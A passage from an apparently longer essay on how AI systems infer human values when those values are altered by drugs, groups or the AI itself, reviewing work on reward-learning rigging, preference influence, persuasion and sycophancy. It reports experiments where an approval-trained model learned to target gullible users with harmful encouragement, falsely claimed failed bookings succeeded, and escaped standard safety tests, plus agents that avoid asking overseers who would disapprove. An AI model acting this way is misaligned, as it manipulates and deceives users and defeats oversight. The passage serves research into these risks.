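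They also warn about people whose feelings are abnormal as well as their decisions. Someone having a panic attack really does feel terrible, so a calm person's choices are a poor substitute for theirs. It would be better to predict what a clear-headed person would choose if they felt the same way. The same applies to opioid withdrawal, because a healthy person who turns down a dose isn't facing the same choice as someone in agony without it.

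A learner could also use other people to estimate the drug's effect instead of the person's values. If the drug lowers other people's preference for refraining by 4 units, and someone observed only on the drug has a preference of −1, their sober preference would be 3. This assumes that the drug affects everyone equally, which is often false. In the experiments on alcohol, for example, aggression increased mainly in people who were already aggressive.

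A learner can also look at how the person behaves in other parts of life. A soldier who is brutal to prisoners when he is with his unit, but patient with his children and neighbours, may have a general concern for others that the unit suppresses, or he may care only about people he knows. The learner needs some theory of how values carry over from one part of life to another before it can use his patience at home to infer whether he cares about prisoners.

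Borrowing from other people fails when the influence affects the whole group. Suppose every member of a sect learned as a child to value obedience above all else. If the learner compares one member with a hundred others, it finds nothing unusual, and their agreement makes it more confident that this person values obedience. Comparing her with outsiders avoids this, but they differ from members in many ways besides the sect's influence. If she grew up in a farming valley, she might have valued tradition highly even without the sect. Replacing her values with those of the average city-dweller would impose one group's upbringing on another. Former members may be closer to her, but they chose to leave, so their values may also differ from hers.

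### Estimating each person's reliability

Some IRL methods learn from many people at once and try to work out whose demonstrations deserve trust. In Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, the method, called IRLEED, assumes that person i chooses according to:

Pᵢ(a) ∝ exp(βᵢ · (R(a) + εᵢ(a)))

Here R is the true reward, which is the same for everyone, and εᵢ is the person's bias, an error in how they perceive that reward. Their precision, βᵢ, plays the same role as β in the noisy-choice formula. IRLEED estimates all three together. It fits each person's bias to their own behaviour and the shared reward to everyone's behaviour, giving more weight to people with higher precision.

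In a simulated grid world, IRLEED's policies did about 30% better on average than those from standard IRL. In one example, the simulated people went to a corner of the grid too often. Standard IRL inferred that the corner was valuable, while IRLEED removed most of this error. On two Atari games, with demonstrations from both a trained program and human players, IRLEED scored 17% higher than a comparable method that treats all demonstrators as equally reliable.

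These tests suit IRLEED because most of the biases are drawn at random, separately for each simulated demonstrator. One overvalues the left corner and another the right, so their errors tend to cancel. But a drug or a domineering group pushes everyone in the same direction, so the errors it causes would not cancel.

Weighting by precision makes this worse. Suppose a sober but careless person refrains from harm 62% of the time, and a drugged but highly focused person refrains only 2% of the time. If both preferences have a strength of 2 units, the careless person's precision is 0.25 and the drugged person's is about 2. When IRLEED updates the shared reward, the drugged person's behaviour therefore counts about eight times as much. Methods like this detect clumsiness, so they don't flag someone who skilfully pursues altered values.

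The bias term could in principle absorb the altered values, but the data don't determine how to divide a person's behaviour between the shared reward and their individual bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that a model could even set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone's behaviour by bias. They discourage this by penalising the squares of the biases. If seven sober people have a preference of 2 and three drugged people have a preference of −2, with equal precision and plenty of data, the squared penalty makes the shared preference the average, 0.8. Penalising the absolute size of the biases would instead give the median, which is 2, but if six of the ten were drugged, the median would be −2.

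IRLEED also assumes that each person behaves in one fixed way. To use it on someone who is drugged only some of the time, a designer would first have to separate the sober and drugged periods with one of the algorithms that locate shifts, then enter the data from each as if it came from a different person.

### Asking the person

The remaining option is to ask people what they value. Asking once isn't enough, because a drugged person may sincerely describe their drugged values. Asking at random times doesn't solve this either. If a person is drugged 30% of the time, about 30% of their answers will come from the drugged state, so the answers will mix drugged and sober values just as the behaviour does. The learner needs to ask at several known times, preferably before, during and after the influence, and keep the answers separate.

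A learner can also ask people what they think of their own preferences. In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed collecting a person's many partial and conflicting preferences and combining them into a single utility function. The person's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences, would help decide how to weight each one and resolve conflicts. Frankfurt's smoker, for example, wants cigarettes but also wants that preference discounted, which a learner could not discover just by watching the person smoke.

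If the person always says "follow what I want when I'm sober", even when drugged, the learner can follow that instruction. But the drugged person may say "follow what I want now". Bernheim and Rangel raise a general objection to relying on such meta-choices, or choices about choices. A meta-choice is another choice made under its own conditions, so treating it as more authoritative needs a justification. Asking the person to choose between the choice and the meta-choice only moves the problem up a level, and the answers at different levels may conflict or form a cycle.

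People also find it hard to describe their preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people in the United States made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI to make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices. The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a person's earlier choices and another copy the person's instructions, and compared how well each predicted the new choices. The analysis covered 267 people.

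| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

As few as two well-chosen earlier choices were as useful as the instructions people wrote. The AI-written instructions did almost as well as the choices, so the problem was what people wrote, not the use of words. People were also poor judges of which method worked for them. When one of the two AIs was better and people had to pick one to act for them, only 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably different from chance.

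This doesn't mean that a learner should trust behaviour over words when someone may have been manipulated, because Ellis and Huang tested how well each source predicted more behaviour of the same kind a few minutes later. If the volunteers had been drugged throughout, their earlier choices would probably have predicted the new ones just as well, and an AI that followed them would have served the values the volunteers had while drugged. Lottery choices also involve little conflict between what people do and what they would like to do. Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases where the two differ, such as when people give too much weight to the present.

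Some AI systems already have to resolve conflicts between a person's instructions and their earlier choices. When the two implied different decisions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think the difference may come from how the companies train their models.

Asking the person is least useful when the manipulation is permanent, because they give the same altered answers every time. It can also fail in the ways described earlier, such as when people defend answers they never gave.

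### Which method suits which manipulation

A learner can combine these methods. It might use recorded doses to measure a drug's effect in some people, model that effect explicitly, and apply the model to others whose doses nobody recorded. The table shows where each method is most likely to work.

| Manipulation | Most suitable method | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary drug, with doses on record | Separate values for each condition | Sober choices in similar situations |
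| Temporary drug, with no record of doses | A filter, corrected for its errors | Evidence of drug use other than the behaviour itself |
| Craving triggered by cues | Setting aside choices near the cues, or an explicit model of temptation | Choices made away from the cues, such as booking a clinic |
| Pressure from a group that the person sometimes leaves | Separate values for each kind of company, and questions in private | Similar choices outside the group |
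| Permanent change in one person | Behaviour from before the change, or similar people | A record that goes back far enough, or a good match |
| Influence on a whole group since childhood | None is reliable; outsiders and former members give weak evidence | Assumptions about what members would otherwise have valued |

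## What changes when the learner can itself influence the person?

In the cases so far, a drug, a group or an experimenter changed the person's values, and the learner only had to work out what had happened. But many AI systems learn what people want while talking to them, so they can change the preferences they are learning about. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll, Stuart Russell and colleagues, gives an example. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it reassures her and orders her fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the original request.

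Nobody told the assistant to change Alice's values, but a system rewarded for satisfying the preferences it observes can get more reward by making them easier to satisfy, as well as by serving them better. In Armstrong's heroin model, the AI did harm because it didn't model its own effect on the person's values, which it was overwriting. Here, an AI that does model its influence can be more dangerous, because it can plan to use that influence.

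### Learning a goal while pursuing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In its main example, a child doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child will ask one parent and adopt whatever goal that parent names. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so the child would earn 10 points with that goal and only 1 with the goal of becoming a doctor.

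Suppose a child will pursue whichever career a parent recommends, and already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If becoming a banker is easier, the child does best by asking the mother. The child then picks the easier goal while appearing to learn which goal to pursue. Similarly, if a man is sober in the morning and drunk in the evening, and his drunken wishes are easier to satisfy, an AI has a reason to ask for his instructions in the evening.

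Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities. *Uninfluenceable* is a stricter condition, under which the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change, so its actions can only help it discover those facts. Which of these conditions the child's process meets depends on what the child believes about the parents.

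| What the child believes | What the choice of parent affects | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides the career | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | The odds are even whoever the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice decides the career | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |

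An agent that can rig its learning may accept a result that is worse by every standard it is considering. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career the child adopts. The child still asks her, because a banker's 10 points minus 1 is more than the 1 point available to a doctor. Asking the father would have been better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's.

The researchers also simulated the choice on a small grid, where the agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them. Until it had an answer, it gave each career half the weight, so it went for the money and credited itself with 4.9 points. It scored −0.1 when judged by the goal both parents would have named. An AI that expects people to disapprove of its plans could avoid asking them for the same reason.

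Making the process unriggable prevents an agent from accepting a result that is certain to be worse by every standard, but it doesn't prevent all manipulation. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game. The agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

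The uninfluenceable condition rules this out, and Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process meet it. Suppose an agent's goal is to maximise whatever reward is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now. It can write the note itself. If its goal is instead to maximise the reward someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

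The drawback is that designers have to decide a lot in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to correct their mistakes as they go lose the guarantee.

For a person's values, the equivalent target is what they would have valued if the AI had never existed. This protects them only from the AI's influence. Without the AI, a woman raised in a closed sect would still have valued obedience, and a drugged man would still have been drugged. The target also excludes good influence. If an AI explains to a man how his diet is harming him and he changes his mind, the AI would have to keep serving the preferences he would have had without the explanation.

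### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their paper, Carroll, Russell and colleagues treat the person's state of mind as part of the world that the AI acts on. At each step, the person is in a cognitive state θ (theta), which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge events. The AI's action can change both the outside world and θ. Because each θ has its own reward function, there may be no best course of action until someone decides which reward function counts.

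In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them, and by his original values the first push is worth −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new values each further push is worth 100. Doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob. If the AI scores each push by the values Bob holds at the time, n pushes earn:

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

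One push loses 100, two break even, and three earn 100. An AI that plans only one step ahead therefore leaves Bob alone, while one that plans three or more steps ahead converts him and keeps pushing.

Making the AI lose more points on the first step only delays this. The researchers consider cases where a single, irreversible change of values is possible. They prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if, in the long run, it can earn more per step afterwards than it ever could without the change. For example, if a push lost the AI a million points and then earned it one extra point a day, the AI would eventually gain more than it lost.

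Restricting AI systems to short-term planning isn't a reliable solution either. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead keeps recommending it, while one that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust. According to the researchers, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

### Eight answers to whose values count

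The paper compares eight objectives that a designer could give the AI. The table shows what the AI would do under each one if Bob starts with his original values.

| Objective | Values that score the AI's actions | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at each moment | The AI converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead | Rewards the AI for creating values that are easy to satisfy |
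| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | The AI converts him, even with only one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person held at the start | The AI leaves him alone | Locks in the starting values, even bad ones |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held at each moment without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve their values beyond that, and can still cause bad influence |
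| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person holds at each moment, but they must develop as they would have without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those the person holds now, looking one step ahead | The AI leaves him alone | Still allows clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Someone has to choose, and the AI may still change the person |
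| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to hold | The AI leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble current practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at that moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. This is closer to final reward, because people judge an answer when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

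Initial reward looks safe in the table only because Bob starts with his own values. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and convert him again if he recovers. An AI that first observed someone while they were drugged for a few hours could also have a reason to keep them drugged.

Scoring an AI's actions by a person's initial values can even lead the AI to change those values. In an example the researchers adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates it and scores each further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because its score depends only on his original ambition. The same example shows how natural shifts reward and privileged reward can go wrong.

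ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) is the paper's own cautious proposal. The AI may follow a plan only if the plan is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of values the person could come to hold. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one that can't be improved under one set of values without becoming worse under another. Doing nothing always passes the first test. In Bob's case nothing else does, because every push is worse than doing nothing under his original values.

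Now suppose Bob is a child and each push is a piano lesson. He hates the first one (−100) and loves every later one (100). The mathematics is identical, so real-time reward would lead an AI to insist on the lessons and ParetoUD would forbid them. Many parents would book the lessons and keep the conspiracy theories away from him, but no rule that uses only these numbers can do both. The researchers make the same point with a different story and conclude that the formal model alone sometimes can't identify the right objective. The right objective also depends on things like how the influence worked and whether Bob could have stopped it, which some philosophical tests of legitimacy take into account.

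The model also cannot directly represent meta-preferences, such as the smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. The researchers suggest adding them, which might help distinguish Bob the pianist from Bob the conspiracy theorist. Their analysis assumes that the AI knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change people. A real system would have to learn both.

### A limit on how far values may move

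Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations, and that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever their designers intend. They propose a limit on this influence. The designer first chooses a baseline, such as the person's development without the AI. For each moment t, the AI's influence Δ(t) is the distance between the preferences the person is expected to have with the AI and those expected under the baseline. The AI must then satisfy two conditions:

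Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every moment t

B is a budget for the whole period up to time T, and δ (delta) is meant to limit how quickly preferences can shift. As written, though, the second condition only limits how far the person can be from the baseline. If δ is 0.5, the AI is allowed to cause a shift of 0.5 in a single step. To limit the speed, the designer would have to restrict how much Δ changes from one step to the next.

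The budget also heavily restricts lasting changes. With B at 10, a permanent shift of 0.5 uses up the budget in 20 steps, even if the person is delighted with the change. An AI could stay within the budget by letting the shift fade, but this might mean undoing something the person had learned.

Both conditions compare average preferences, which leaves a loophole like the one in the chess example. Suppose an AI is equally likely to make someone much more or much less religious. The average doesn't change, so Δ is zero and the AI has used none of its budget. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would detect this.

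Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor instead of no tutor. They accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path includes addiction, discrimination or violence. For someone with an addiction, a tight limit could prevent the AI from helping them recover. They leave others to work out the baseline, the measure of distance and the sizes of the limits.

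They have a separate rule for beliefs. When a factual belief shapes someone's preferences, the AI must not make that belief less accurate on average. The distinction between beliefs and values helps in interpreting the language-model experiments, most of which measure beliefs, opinions or actions instead of values.

### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when its reward is a thumbs-up from the user. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was small and already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its answers. The researchers trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the updated model.

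When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model quickly learned to behave badly. It encouraged people who were tempted by drugs or violence. When a booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to try it.

Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending heroin, so the researchers also ran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could do this because the users' descriptions contained clues about their character, such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Harming the susceptible users therefore didn't reduce the approval it received from everyone else. The model still targeted susceptible users when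 the clues didn't mention gullibility.

This makes the behaviour hard to detect. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

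In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that the risks of personalised AI, including manipulation and locked-in values, are manageable if universal safety rules limit the personalisation. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that such rules would be difficult to enforce, because the harm appears only with particular users. But their users were simulated and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit people's weaknesses, but not that the model changed anyone's values, since the susceptible users in the therapy conversations wanted encouragement from the start.

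### Persuading real people

The largest experiments with real people measured political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by about 12 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

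The researchers also built a system designed explicitly to change people's minds. They trained a *reward model* on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained less, 0.6 points on average.

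Most of the persuasion seems to have worked through beliefs. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence was most effective, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, was less effective than telling the models only to be persuasive. Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so these methods would probably break Kanwal and Tran's rule about beliefs.

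Opinions don't always lead to action, and an IRL system learns from actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, for causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They ran two experiments with 14,779 people in total. Compared with talking to an AI about something neutral, talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

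An IRL system that watched people sign could easily mistake the increase in signing for a change in values. If 20% of people would have signed without the conversation and 40% sign after it, then with β at 1, their inferred preference for signing rises from −1.39 to −0.41. But the increase was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI seems mostly to have prompted them to act on views they already held. Changes in opinion were concentrated among people who had not been supporters.

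Of the eight strategies, providing information about the issue was the most effective at changing opinions and the least effective at getting people to sign. Across all eight, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.18. With so few strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiment can't rule out a strong relationship. In the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of models and instructions, the correlation was 0.05, which is also an imprecise estimate.

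### Flattery

An AI can influence someone without arguing for anything. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how readily 11 language models approve of what users have done. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

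In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half to a version that didn't flatter them. Afterwards, the flattered group rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated the AI's answers 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

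Everyone in the experiment used an AI, so it isn't clear which version had the effect. The flattering version may have made people more stubborn, or the other version may have made them more conciliatory. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

The result doesn't show that anyone came to care less about their friends or family. Someone who believes they did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise, however much they value the relationship. The flattering AI was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, so it may have narrowed people's attention, as alcohol seems to do, without changing their values.

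### Real conversations and their ratings

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They considered value judgements at risk when the user handed moral questions over to the AI, for example by repeatedly asking whether a partner was abusive and accepting its answer.

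Severe cases were rare. The most common, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and ended relationships or confronted people because of them. They found distorted actions in 0.018%, often when someone sent a message the AI had written and then felt the message wasn't really them. They found no distorted value judgements.

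This is only weak evidence that Claude left users' values alone. The method relied on signs within the same conversation, such as a user expressing regret. Someone whose values have changed judges the result by the new values and may not regret it. The clearest evidence that chatbots can affect values still comes from the small experiments in which chatbots briefly shifted people's value ratings or changed their moral judgements for two weeks.

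In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of risk. When the distortion had visibly happened, conversations that had distorted someone's beliefs still did better than average, and most of the people who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret. Conversations that had distorted actions or value judgements did much worse, probably because users often regretted the result. Training on these ratings would therefore reward influence that people don't notice, while discouraging influence that they notice and regret.

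Developers don't have to train on raw ratings, however. The researchers also tested a *preference model*, which scores possible answers during training. This one had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave it up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite harmful deference, such as a user asking the AI to make a moral decision for them. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't substantially change the share that encouraged this deference. Training with this model might therefore not make harmful deference much worse, but it wouldn't correct an AI that already encouraged it.
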